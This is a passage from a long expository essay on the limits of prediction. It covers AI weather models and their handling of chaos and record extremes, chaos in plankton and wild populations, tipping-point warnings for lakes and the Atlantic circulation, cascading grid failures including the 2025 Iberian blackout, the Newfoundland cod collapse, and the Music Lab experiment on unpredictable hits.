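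Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because improving a forecast made on 1 January for 25 January requires the weather of 25 January. Almost all of the 33 days lie within the period to which Vonich and Hakim fitted the starting states, so the figure measures how well GraphCast can reproduce a month they already knew. The fit is still remarkable, because the adjustments to two states had to improve 128 later ones and were on average no larger than typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's current state. Most of the benefit came from adjustments specific to each day, which a forecaster can't apply in advance. When Vonich and Hakim added the average adjustment to every starting state, errors fell by only 1–2%.

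Vonich and Hakim argue that the real atmosphere must be predictable for at least this long at large scales, and that errors in small-scale weather may affect large patterns only weakly. But the adjustments may also compensate for errors in GraphCast. When they started another AI model, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, from the same states, the squared error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Part of the difference is because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two adjusted states and omits some variables.

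The procedure might also exploit quirks of the network, just as altering a few pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Vonich and Hakim think this unlikely, partly because the average adjustment makes physical sense. It strengthens the tropical circulation, which other studies suggest is too weak in ERA5. They propose trying the adjusted states in a physics model, which would be a more independent test.

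### The missing growth of tiny errors

The way errors grow in AI weather models is another reason for caution about the 33 days. In a detailed physics model, the smaller the initial difference between two runs, the faster it multiplies, which is why Lorenz's forecast horizon is finite. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather lacked this behaviour. Small differences did grow exponentially, so the model was chaotic, but tiny ones grew no faster than larger ones. Vonich and Hakim found the same in GraphCast, where differences doubled about once a day. We can't use a model that lacks the process thought to limit forecasts to show that the process is unimportant in the real atmosphere.

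Hassanzadeh and colleagues looked for the cause by training AI models to predict the state of the atmosphere 24 hours earlier instead of 24 hours later, using the same network design and ERA5 data. The backward model's anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for the forward model.

In theory, the backward model should have failed almost at once. Friction and mixing erase small differences over time, as when milk spreads through coffee. A backward calculation has to recreate those differences, and it enormously magnifies any small error in the present state. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the equations of simple systems backward, the solutions did blow up.

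They then turned to Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates weather on two scales. Its 8 slow variables stand for large weather patterns, and its 256 fast ones stand for small-scale processes and change about ten times as quickly. They trained 12 networks of the same design, six to predict forward in time and six to predict backward. Some learned from the slow variables alone and others from all 264, with time steps of one, five or ten times the step used to solve the equations.

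The networks trained on the coarsest data (slow variables only, longest time step) behaved like AI weather models. They forecast well and could predict the past, but they lacked the fast growth of tiny errors, and errors in the slow variables grew at only about an eighth of the true rate. The networks trained on all the variables at the shortest time step behaved like the equations, in that tiny errors grew fast and backward predictions blew up. Their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the coarsely trained networks.

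Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, which advance the forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally combine them to take as few steps as possible. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one alone. As the step shrank from 24 hours to 1, tiny errors grew faster and the useful forecast range fell from 9.3 days to 2.0.

Their explanation for all this is that coarse data, with wide grid spacing and long time steps, contain few of the small, fast motions in which errors first grow, such as those in thunderstorms. The network can still learn the average effect of thunderstorms on the surrounding air, because that effect appears in the coarse data, and it avoids the fast-growing errors that come with simulating storms. A physics model has to simulate the storms or use approximate formulas, which bring errors of their own.

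The Lorenz 96 experiment supports this account well because its networks share one design and differ in their training data. The Pangu-Weather result is weaker evidence because a two-day forecast takes 48 steps with the hourly network and two with the daily one, so the hourly network's own mistakes have more chances to accumulate. The hourly network also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, which Hassanzadeh and colleagues treat as a warning sign. But the number of steps can't be the whole explanation, because Lorenz 96 networks that learned only the slow variables generally lacked the fast growth even at the shortest step.

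Designers train AI ensembles to represent uncertainty, but two studies did not find the fast growth of small errors in them. In September 2026 Chen and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and NeuralGCM, which combines physics equations with a neural network. In all four, differences between members extended to larger scales over five days, as they should. At scales of about 400 kilometres, three of the models started with as much spread as they could reach, so the test could not reveal any fast growth. NeuralGCM started with less than a tenth of the physics ensemble's spread at that scale and did not catch up. The comparison used only one start date, and NeuralGCM's coarse grid may partly explain its result. However, Selz and Craig also found the fast growth missing when they tested GenCast with tiny disturbances.

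An ensemble in which errors grow too slowly could be overconfident. Wessel and colleagues found GenCast and WeatherNext 2 well calibrated for temperature a few days ahead, so this problem has not shown up there so far. Hassanzadeh and colleagues worry more about forecasts months ahead and simulations of future climate, where the missing processes may matter more.

### Weather without precedent

Most forecast scores average over ordinary days, but warnings matter most when the weather is unlike anything on record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested how well the AI model FourCastNet forecasts cyclones stronger than those in its training data. They trained versions of it on ERA5 after removing the strongest tropical cyclones, roughly Categories 3 to 5, then used them to forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones.

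These versions badly underestimated the storms. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any tropical storm in the training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Versions trained with the same amount of data removed at random did far better, so the missing storms caused the error, not the smaller data set. All the versions were about equally accurate on everyday weather, so an ordinary score would not have revealed the problem.

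When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the model still had some skill there. In the Western Pacific, it forecast 3 of 13 storms about as well as a model trained on all the data. It had evidently learned from strong cyclones in other basins. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in the same way, probably because they draw their energy from a different process.

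Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They identified readings in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month: 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast, had smaller errors on these cases than the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost all lead times. The AI models did worse when records were broken by larger margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data.

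Critics of this conclusion point out that HRES is a single simulated future, whereas the AI models predict something close to an average of possible futures. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 38, 40 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The average is 39, so a model that predicts averages never forecasts a record, and it is 3 degrees too low whenever one occurs. A single simulation produces one of the four values. It forecasts records as often as they occur, but three quarters of those forecasts are false alarms. Neither model has more information, and an ensemble could express that information as a 25% chance of a record.

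Scoring only record-breaking days also favours models that exaggerate. In the example, the single simulation has a typical (root-mean-square) error of 3.7 degrees on those days, compared with 3 degrees for the average forecast. If the simulation always ran 2 degrees too hot, its error on those days would fall to 2.4 degrees, even though it would forecast twice as many records as occur.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that misses and false alarms do differ sharply between models. Zhang also led the study of records. Their figures below are for record heat over land in 2022, forecast one to ten days ahead. Aurora is an AI model from Microsoft.

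| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms | Records forecast for each one that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

When Biegert and colleagues scored only record-breaking days, HRES generally came first. At longer lead times, it came last on a score that also counts false alarms, though that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. When they separated the information in each forecast from its calibration, the models were similar, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind. An earlier paper led by Biegert, *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative about extremes in most settings after all models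 received the same statistical correction.

These objections don't explain everything that Zhang and colleagues found. HRES forecast about as many cold and wind records as occurred in 2022, so exaggeration can't account for its smaller errors on those records. Zhang and colleagues also checked the days on which a model forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

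In a fairer test, Wessel and colleagues compared the ECMWF physics ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, on record heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than every member of the physics ensemble had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

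A standard statistical correction cut the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2. Most of these misses therefore came from a narrow spread and other systematic errors that forecasters can correct. The AI ensembles still did better on scores that also count false alarms. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw physics ensemble's Brier score for record heat by 24%, compared with 14% for the statistical correction.

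The result also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. ERA5 contains 622,799 cases of record heat for 2022 and ECMWF's operational estimates of the weather contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues used the operational estimates for their main results. When they switched to ERA5, much of the AI advantage disappeared and the physics ensemble did better at some times of day. They then checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations, where the AI ensembles were again ahead. Even so, 50–52% of the record temperatures at the stations were higher than any member of the AI ensembles had forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

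Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and also found them better than the physics ensemble on record heat and cold, with mixed results for wind. For heat two days ahead, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's advantage came from occasions when no record fell and the model had rightly given a record a lower probability than the physics ensemble had. That is useful to anyone for whom false alarms are a problem, but it doesn't mean that the model is better at predicting the records that do occur. The AI advantage was larger still for heat far beyond the old records, but that result is based on only 28 cases, some of which probably belong to the same heatwaves.

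Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison of single forecasts for 2020. For temperature, the ranking reversed when they changed the data they checked the forecasts against. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on record cases whichever data they used. The wind results are therefore the strongest remaining evidence that physics-based models have an advantage.

The heat results are consistent with the cyclone experiment, because a local record may still fall within the range of a model's global training data. A temperature that London has never had may be ordinary in Madrid. Forecasting such a record resembles the test in which Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for one ocean, and FourCastNet had some success with that. Forecasting a storm stronger than any in the global training data is harder, and nobody has yet repeated that test with the new AI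 ensembles.

AI ensembles predict a cyclone's path well but its strength less well. Chalumeau and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025. But the peak winds it forecast were too weak, and its spread did not match its errors. AI models may also be weaker on rare tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather beat physics models on cyclone tracks overall but did worse on storms that turned abruptly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Whether AI ensembles can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall remains an open question, and both studies of AI ensembles on temperature records cover a single year.

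### What other systems lack

AI weather models had unusually good training data. Forty years of ERA5 at six-hour intervals provide about 58,000 snapshots of the entire globe, and the physics of storms hasn't changed in that time. Quarterly figures for a country's economic output provide only 160 numbers over the same length of time, during which its laws, banks and technology change. An AI model of an economy may therefore not do as well, even with a network as good as GraphCast's.

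Forecasts are also harder to score in other fields. Weather researchers had hundreds of thousands of record readings, and the ranking of their models still depended on which score they used and which data they treated as the truth. Someone who forecasts financial crises or the collapse of fisheries may have only a few dozen cases, too few to settle which model is best.

Forecasts don't change the weather, but they can change its effects on people. If a heat warning leads a city to open cooling centres, the temperature forecast is no less accurate, but a forecast of deaths made at the same time may turn out too high because the warning worked. Skill at predicting weather therefore doesn't automatically carry over to predicting its effects on people.

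The finding about coarse data may carry over better to other systems. A weather model can forecast large patterns well without representing the small-scale detail beneath them, and a model might likewise forecast a region's electricity demand without representing individual households. But a model that forecasts well from partial data may still be wrong about the effects of an action. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite simplified models that learned from only some of a system's variables and failed to reproduce its response to an outside influence. Sun and colleagues, however, cite a study co-authored by Hakim in which AI weather models predicted the atmosphere's response to local disturbances unlike anything in their training data.

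## Ecosystems, climate thresholds and infrastructure networks

Ecologists typically have one count of a species per year for a few decades, far less data than the forty years of global snapshots available to weather forecasters. Researchers who study blackouts or the collapse of an ocean current have even fewer cases, so they rely on laboratory experiments, simplified models and the histories of a few disasters.

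### Chaos in a plankton tank

The best-controlled test for chaos in an ecosystem used 90 litres of Baltic Sea water in a plastic container. For more than eight years, researchers kept the temperature, salinity and daily hours of light constant. Twice a week they counted the bacteria, the algae, the small animals that graze on them, and the predators and scavengers. *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community* (Benincà, Huisman and colleagues, 2008) analysed 2,319 days of these counts.

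Benincà and colleagues kept a plankton community under constant conditions, yet its populations rose and fell by several orders of magnitude. They trained a neural network to predict each group's abundance from its own earlier abundance and that of its prey and predators. The R² for most groups was between 0.70 and 0.90 a few days ahead, but much lower at 15 to 30 days.

Random disturbances can also make predictions less accurate over time, so the researchers looked for evidence that would distinguish chaos from noise. After a few time steps, the network predicted every group better than the best linear model did, which suggests that the counts followed a nonlinear rule. The researchers then estimated the Lyapunov exponent in two ways. The direct method finds moments when the tank was in nearly the same state and measures how fast the states that followed diverged. It gave 0.057 per day,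 but noise also contributes to that divergence. The indirect method uses a fitted model to calculate how much a tiny difference would grow at each step, which leaves the noise out. It gave 0.04 per day, with a lower confidence bound of 0.03.

Benincà and colleagues conclude that long-term prediction of species numbers can be "fundamentally impossible". Under the horizon formula, an error growing at 0.057 per day doubles every 12 days, so it grows only about 2.4 to 5.5 times in 15 to 30 days. Forecasts that reached the tolerable error in that time must have started with errors a fifth to two fifths of that size. If chaos were the only obstacle, a tenfold smaller starting error would extend the forecasts by about 40 days.

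Chaos is rarely the only obstacle to ecological forecasting. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, simulated a chaotic population, treated one run as the truth and tried to forecast it with another. When they knew the growth rate poorly, a more accurate starting count hardly helped. When they added chance births and deaths to the true population, forecasts stayed accurate for only a very short time, however much else the forecaster knew.

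They also recalculated the horizon of each group in the tank, defined as the time at which R² fell below 0.6. Groups with more feeding links seemed to have shorter horizons, but with so few groups the pattern could be due to chance. Benincà and colleagues suggest that many food webs lose their predictability within 5 to 15 generations, as this one did, but a single experiment that nobody has repeated at that length can't establish that.

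### How common chaos is in the wild

For a long time, surveys of wild populations found almost no chaos. The largest recent one classed 1 record out of 634 as chaotic. Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022), in *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, suspected the method. Most surveys had fitted models in which next year's population depends only on this year's, and such models treat the effects of predators, prey and disease as noise. The method that Rogers and colleagues trusted most works as follows:

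1. Describe each moment in a species' record by its latest count and several earlier ones. The earlier counts carry traces of the other species that nobody measured.
2. For each moment, find similar moments elsewhere in the record and fit a simple rule that predicts the next count from them.
3. Read off from each rule how much a small change in the counts would alter the next one. Combine these factors along the whole record to get the Lyapunov exponent. If it is clearly positive, class the record as chaotic.

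They tested this method and five others on simulated populations whose true behaviour they knew. This method wrongly found chaos in 4% of the non-chaotic records and missed it in 29% of the chaotic ones. The direct method that Benincà and colleagues used for their first estimate wrongly found chaos in 66% of the non-chaotic records, so their second estimate is much better evidence.

Rogers and colleagues then applied the method to the 172 field records, out of 4,471 in a global database, that were long and clean enough. It classed 34% as chaotic, or 30% after they removed a few doubtful cases. When they limited the method to the latest count, it classed only about 10% as chaotic. If the error rates from the simulations hold for real records, the true share is closer to 45%, because the method misses more chaotic records than it falsely identifies.

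About 80% of plankton records were chaotic, compared with 43% for insects, 29% for bony fish, 18% for birds and 16% for mammals. Among chaotic populations, the exponent was roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of body mass, so an animal 64 times heavier has a prediction horizon about twice as long.

These records are short and unevenly collected. Birds and mammals supply 58% of them but make up less than 1% of species. Nearly all the plankton records came from one place, though a separate set from three lakes gave similar results. Many ecologists have only 30 observations, and when Rogers and colleagues cut the chaotic records down to that length, 42% no longer looked chaotic.

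An ecosystem can also be chaotic at some times and not at others. In *Intermittent instability is widespread in plankton communities* (2023), Rogers and colleagues found that small differences grew fastest in spring, when plankton multiply quickly, and that broad groups were easier to predict than single species. A lake manager may therefore be able to usefully forecast total algae in August even if a forecast of one species in April would fail.

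### Forecasts of nature, scored against the future

Tests on past data can make a model look more accurate than it is, because its builders have often already seen the data. Since 2021, the Ecological Forecasting Initiative has run a contest in which teams forecast measurements before a network of American field stations makes them. Olsson, Carey and colleagues analysed a year of entries for seven lakes in *What can we learn from 100,000 freshwater forecasts* (2025). They compared forecasts made 1 to 30 days ahead with the historical average for the day of the year.

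Only 10 of 29 models beat that average for water temperature, and only 6 of 15 did for dissolved oxygen. Models built on lake physics were the best for about the first ten days. After that, their accuracy declined along with that of the weather forecasts they used as input. XGBoost, a general machine-learning method with no knowledge of lakes, was the only model that beat the average at every lead time up to 30 days.

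The models beat the historical average by the most at lakes where 2023 was unusually warm, so that the average was a poor guide. At four of the seven lakes, even the successful models beat it only within the first 12 days. Many of the weaker models were overconfident. Their forecasts included uncertainty in the weather but not errors in the models' own equations.

These results probably overstate how well scientists can forecast living things. Water temperature depends mostly on physics, and Olsson and colleagues left out chlorophyll, the measure of algae, because of data problems. In an earlier round of the same contest, entrants predicted when eight forests would turn green in spring. *Predicting spring phenology in deciduous broadleaf forests* (Wheeler, Dietze and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 models over 192,536 predictions and found that those based on the historical average for the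 date did best.

Historical averages become poor predictors when the climate changes, and AI models trained on present-day data can too. *Tabular Foundation Models as Emulators for Forecasting Terrestrial Ecosystem Dynamics* (2026) tests AI models that imitate a detailed simulation of forests. All of them were trained on present-day conditions, and their errors were several times larger under future climates, whether emissions were low or high. None reproduced the growth in biomass that the simulation showed by 2060. The test compares the AI models with the simulation rather than with real forests, so it doesn't show what real forests will do.

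### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

Someone who can't forecast a system in detail might still notice that it is close to a tipping point. The idea behind most such warnings is that a system recovers more slowly from small knocks as it nears the threshold, much as a canoe with too much weight up high rolls back sluggishly before it capsizes. The simplest equation with a tipping point shows why:

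dx/dt = a − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as the clarity of a lake, and a measures how far external conditions are from the threshold. While a is positive, x settles at √a. Once a drops below zero, x has no steady value and falls without limit.

1. Knock the state slightly away from √a, by an amount u. Put x = √a + u into the equation and drop the tiny u² term. This leaves du/dt = −2√a · u, so the disturbance fades at the rate k = 2√a.
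2. Let conditions worsen. As a shrinks towards zero, so does k. When a has fallen to a quarter of its old value, recovery takes twice as long.
3. Add random shocks, such as storms. With slow recovery, the system still carries the effect of one storm when the next arrives, so the effects pile up. For shocks of constant strength, the variance is proportional to 1/k and doubles when k halves.
4. Compare each measurement with the one before. The correlation between two measurements a time s apart, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−ks). With weekly measurements it is 0.37 if k is 1 per week and 0.78 if k is 0.25.

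Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the standard warning signs of an approaching threshold. Researchers can calculate them without knowing the system's equations, which makes them attractive for studying ecosystems and climate.

### Warnings and false alarms in lakes

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011) tested the warning signs on a whole lake. Small fish dominated Peter Lake, near the border of Wisconsin and Michigan. Over three years the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, until the food web reorganised around the new predator. They left a neighbouring lake alone for comparison. The warning signs appeared in Peter Lake more than a year before the change was complete.

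The comparison lake makes this strong evidence that slowing recovery can be observed in nature. But the team treated only one lake, knew which change was coming and chose what to measure accordingly. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*, Carpenter says the method needs intense, continuous monitoring.

A later experiment at the same lakes, published in 2017, tested whether a warning leaves enough time to act. Michael Pace's team fertilised a lake to provoke a bloom of harmful algae and stopped as soon as the indicators crossed limits set beforehand. The bloom faded, while a large one developed in another lake that the team kept fertilising. The team could stop adding fertiliser at once, which a government regulating hundreds of farms can't do.

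Early warning indicators have done less well in lakes without such careful monitoring. Gsell and colleagues (2016) applied four common indicators to five freshwater ecosystems that had undergone sudden, lasting shifts. Some gave warnings years ahead, but their reliability varied and they seldom agreed. Choosing what to measure also required knowing what had driven the shift. A study of the central Baltic Sea, *Early Detection of Ecosystem Regime Shifts*, also found clear warnings from some indicators and weak ones or none from others. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, examined plankton records from lakes around the world. Most indicators did no better than chance, and a recent machine-learning detector also performed poorly. Few of the abrupt changes they found were tipping points of the kind the theory describes.

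That matters because shallow lakes are the ecosystems where theory most strongly predicts that the warning signs will work, according to the June 2026 review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*.

Warnings can fail to appear when a single large shock pushes a system over the threshold while it still recovers quickly from small disturbances, or when conditions change faster than the system can respond. False alarms arise when something other than an approaching threshold, such as stormier weather, raises the variance. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show the warning signs without ever tipping.

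Testing warning signs only on systems that collapsed also makes the signs look more reliable than they are. In 2012 Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated populations that had no approaching threshold and picked out those that crashed by chance. The records of these crashes often showed the warning signs, because a chance run of declines looks like slow recovery.

Even a fairly accurate indicator raises mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose 20 lakes in 1,000 are about to tip, and the indicator flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It flags 16 lakes correctly and 196 wrongly. A manager could use the flags to decide which lakes to inspect, but an automated system that acted on every flag would be wrong more than nine times in ten.

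### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm, salty water north near the surface. The water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt helps the water sink, so if rain and meltwater dilute it, the current weakens and carries less salt north, which weakens it further. This feedback could produce a tipping point. A collapse would cool north-western Europe and shift tropical rains.

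In 2023 Peter Ditlevsen and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated when the Atlantic overturning circulation might collapse, with a central estimate of 2057 and a 95% range from 2025 to 2095. Continuous measurements across the Atlantic began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They assumed that the circulation obeys an equation like the one above and has moved towards its threshold at a steady pace since the 1920s.

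Because k = 2√a, a steady fall in a makes k² fall along a straight line that reaches zero at the tipping point. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen fitted the whole record statistically, but their estimate depends on the same extrapolation, which is very sensitive to the measured recovery rate, k. Suppose the measured rate fell from 1 to 0.8 over 50 years. Its square fell from 1 to 0.64, and the line reaches zero 139 years after the start. If the rate actually fell to 0.9, the line reaches zero after 263 years.

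In a 2024 paper, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued more broadly that the uncertainties are "too large to predict tipping times". They questioned the assumption of a steady approach to a simple threshold and noted that temperatures in one patch of ocean reflect other influences besides the circulation. Nineteenth-century temperatures also come from scattered ships, and scientists fill the gaps statistically. As coverage improves, the variance and autocorrelation of the record can change even if the ocean doesn't. When they repeated the calculation with different stand-ins for the circulation and different data sets, the estimated tipping dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

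The reply's criticism of the date is convincing. The method gives a date whenever recovery appears to slow, whether or not there is a threshold ahead, and its 95% range leaves out uncertainty about the method's assumptions. Ben-Yami and colleagues neither showed nor claimed that the circulation is safe.

In 2024 René van Westen, Michael Kliphuis and Henk Dijkstra made the circulation collapse in a full climate model by gradually adding fresh water over some two thousand simulated years. About 25 years before the collapse, the model showed a more specific warning sign, a change in the salt and fresh water that the current carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic. But they had to add far more fresh water than Greenland's melting ice now supplies.

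Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation could shut down. Jonathan Baker and colleagues subjected 34 climate models to extreme warming or extreme inflows of fresh water. The circulation weakened greatly in many of them but never stopped altogether, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues looked at model runs that continue past 2100 and found that the northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70% of those with high emissions, 37% with intermediate emissions and 25% with low emissions. The results differ partly because Baker's team counted a weak, shallow current as survival while Drijfhout's team counted it as shutdown, and Drijfhout's team also looked further ahead.

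The percentages are shares of model runs, not probabilities. The models share some errors, and no one has observed a collapse to check them against. The results do suggest that emissions affect the risk, and a government can act on that without knowing when a collapse would happen.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power grid operators can forecast much of what they need because demand and sunshine follow daily and seasonal cycles. *Lyapunov Exponents in Power Systems* (2026) surveys attempts to calculate how far ahead such forecasts can go. A Tunisian study suggests that the horizon for peak demand shortens as cooling makes up more of the load. A study of rooftop solar panels found a Lyapunov exponent so close to zero that forecasts could extend extremely far ahead. According to the survey, this result comes from the regular cycle of the sun, and the estimate is doubtful. Neither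 calculation concerns blackouts, in which the failure of one part causes others to fail.

In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues published an influential model of such failures. It has two networks, one of power stations and one of communication hubs. Each station needs one particular hub to control it, and each hub needs one particular station for electricity. The failure spreads as follows:

1. Some power stations fail, and the hubs that depend on them lose electricity.
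2. The loss of those hubs splits the communication network. Hubs cut off from its main part stop working.
3. The stations that depend on those hubs fail too, which splits the power network and cuts off more stations.
4. The failure passes back and forth until it dies out or nothing works.

For large random networks with an average of k links per node, the surviving share P has a simple formula. If a share p of the stations survives the initial damage, a single network without the second one satisfies P = p(1 − e^(−kP)), because a node works only if it is connected to the main part. With two networks, both a node and its partner must be connected, so P = p(1 − e^(−kP))². With four links per node the results are:

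| Stations destroyed at the start | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | none |

A single network shrinks gradually and disappears only when 75% of its nodes are gone. The pair looks almost as robust until it suddenly collapses completely. Someone who had seen it survive 20% and 30% damage would have little reason to expect the collapse.

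The model shows that mutual dependence can cause abrupt collapse, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Real communication hubs have batteries, and many power stations can run without the hubs. Later work by members of the same group found that the collapse becomes gradual if enough nodes can function independently. Buldyrev and colleagues cited Italy's blackout of September 2003 as a real example, but the official European investigation traced it to overloaded lines, starting with one in Switzerland that discharged into a tree.

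### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all power. A Spanish government committee reported on the blackout in June, and an expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, published its factual findings in October. Both reports describe a cascading failure that spread through changes in the grid's voltage.

In the half hour before, power had begun to oscillate between Iberia and the rest of Europe. Operators damped the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France. Both steps tend to raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines push it up. According to the Spanish report, too few plants that could hold the voltage down were running that day, and some of those running did less than the rules required.

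At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Solar and other plants across southern Spain disconnected within about 20 seconds. Many generators disconnect automatically when the voltage is too high, to protect their equipment. Here each disconnection removed a plant that had been holding the voltage down and reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose again and more plants disconnected. The system collapsed less than half a minute after the first large loss. Automatic defences cut off customers to balance supply and demand, but this couldn't prevent the collapse, and taking load off the lines tends to raise the voltage further.

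Buldyrev's model leaves out voltage, and in Iberia the power network was still connected when the cascade began. Mobile networks failed across both countries, but mostly after the collapse, as their batteries ran down. The blackout therefore supports the general point that dependence can spread a failure, but this failure spread by a route the model does not include.

ENTSO-E said that no earlier blackout in continental Europe had come from such a cascade of rising voltage. An AI system trained on records of those blackouts would have had no example to learn from. Engineers understood the physics, so a simulation with the right voltage settings could have shown the danger. Investigators can reconstruct the event second by second, although they lacked data from some of the plants that disconnected. They can't estimate from one blackout how likely another is.

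### The collapse of Newfoundland's cod

The cod stock off Newfoundland and Labrador collapsed under managers who forecast its size every year. Trawlers, most of them foreign, caught about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and the stock then shrank. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and set quotas designed to remove only about a fifth of the fishable cod each year. Scientists expected the stock to recover, and for several years their assessments showed it recovering.

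Nobody can count cod directly, so the assessments relied partly on research surveys, which had begun only in the late 1970s, and partly on commercial trawlers' catch per hour. Catch per hour depends on the number of fish and on how easy they are to catch. If the number halves while better sonar and experience make each fish twice as easy to find, catch per hour stays the same. Cod also gather in dense groups, and the trawlers could keep finding the remaining groups.

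The error led to heavier fishing. If scientists believe there are twice as many cod as there are, a quota meant to take a fifth of them takes two fifths. As the stock shrinks, the trawlers concentrate on the remaining groups, so the catch rate still looks healthy. Inshore fishermen, who waited with fixed gear for cod to come to the coast, reported falling catches during the 1980s. In their assessments, scientists gave more weight to the trawlers' records, which were more complete. A learning system trained on those records could have predicted the next year's catch rate well and still missed the decline in the stock.

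In 1989 government scientists concluded that they had greatly overestimated the stock. Under the usual rule, the quota would have been 125,000 tonnes, less than half the previous year's 266,000. The minister, facing job losses in hundreds of coastal towns, set it at 235,000. In July 1992 the government closed the fishery, and more than 30,000 people lost their jobs.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the cod collapse was due to fishing. In 1994 Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers concluded that overfishing was the main cause and found little support for an environmental one. Others point to unusually cold water in the early 1990s and to the collapse of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. The effects of fishing, cold and hunger are hard to separate because all three hit the stock within a few years, and there is no unfished Newfoundland stock for comparison. Crews also threw away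 small cod without recording them, so the number killed by fishing is uncertain too.

The closure was meant to last two years but lasted 32. In 2023 government scientists extended their model back to 1954 and, because of the longer record, lowered the threshold below which they classify the stock as critical. This moved the cod from the "critical" to the "cautious" category, though the number of fish had not changed. The government reopened the commercial fishery the following year.

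## Experiments and prediction contests on human lives and choices

Researchers can run several copies of a small market at once to see whether the same outcome recurs, which they can't do with the cod collapse. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* to find out why experts so often fail to predict which songs, books and films will be hits.

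### One market, eight histories

Salganik and colleagues put 48 songs by little-known bands on a website, the Music Lab, and ran two experiments with 14,341 people in total. Most came from a site popular with American teenagers. Visitors could listen to songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to see only the names of the bands and songs, and the rest to one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

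The eight worlds had the same songs, the same starting conditions and similar people. A forecaster who knew everything about the songs and teenagers' tastes would have had to make the same forecast for all eight, and would have been wrong to the extent that their outcomes differed. Salganik and colleagues measured this difference as the average gap in a song's market share between two worlds. Some gap would arise even without social influence, because no two groups of 700 people have identical tastes. They therefore split the independent group in half at random, 1,000 times, and measured the gap between the halves. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did.

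In the first experiment the songs appeared in random order, and in the second the most downloaded songs were at the top. The second arrangement produced bigger hits and larger differences between worlds. If all the songs had been equally popular, each would have had 2% of the downloads. Ormerod and Glass (2009) report in *Predictability in an 'Unpredictable' Artificial Cultural Market* that the winning song had 4–5% where people chose independently, 5–10% where they saw download counts with the songs in random order, and 13–19% where they saw the songs ranked by downloads.

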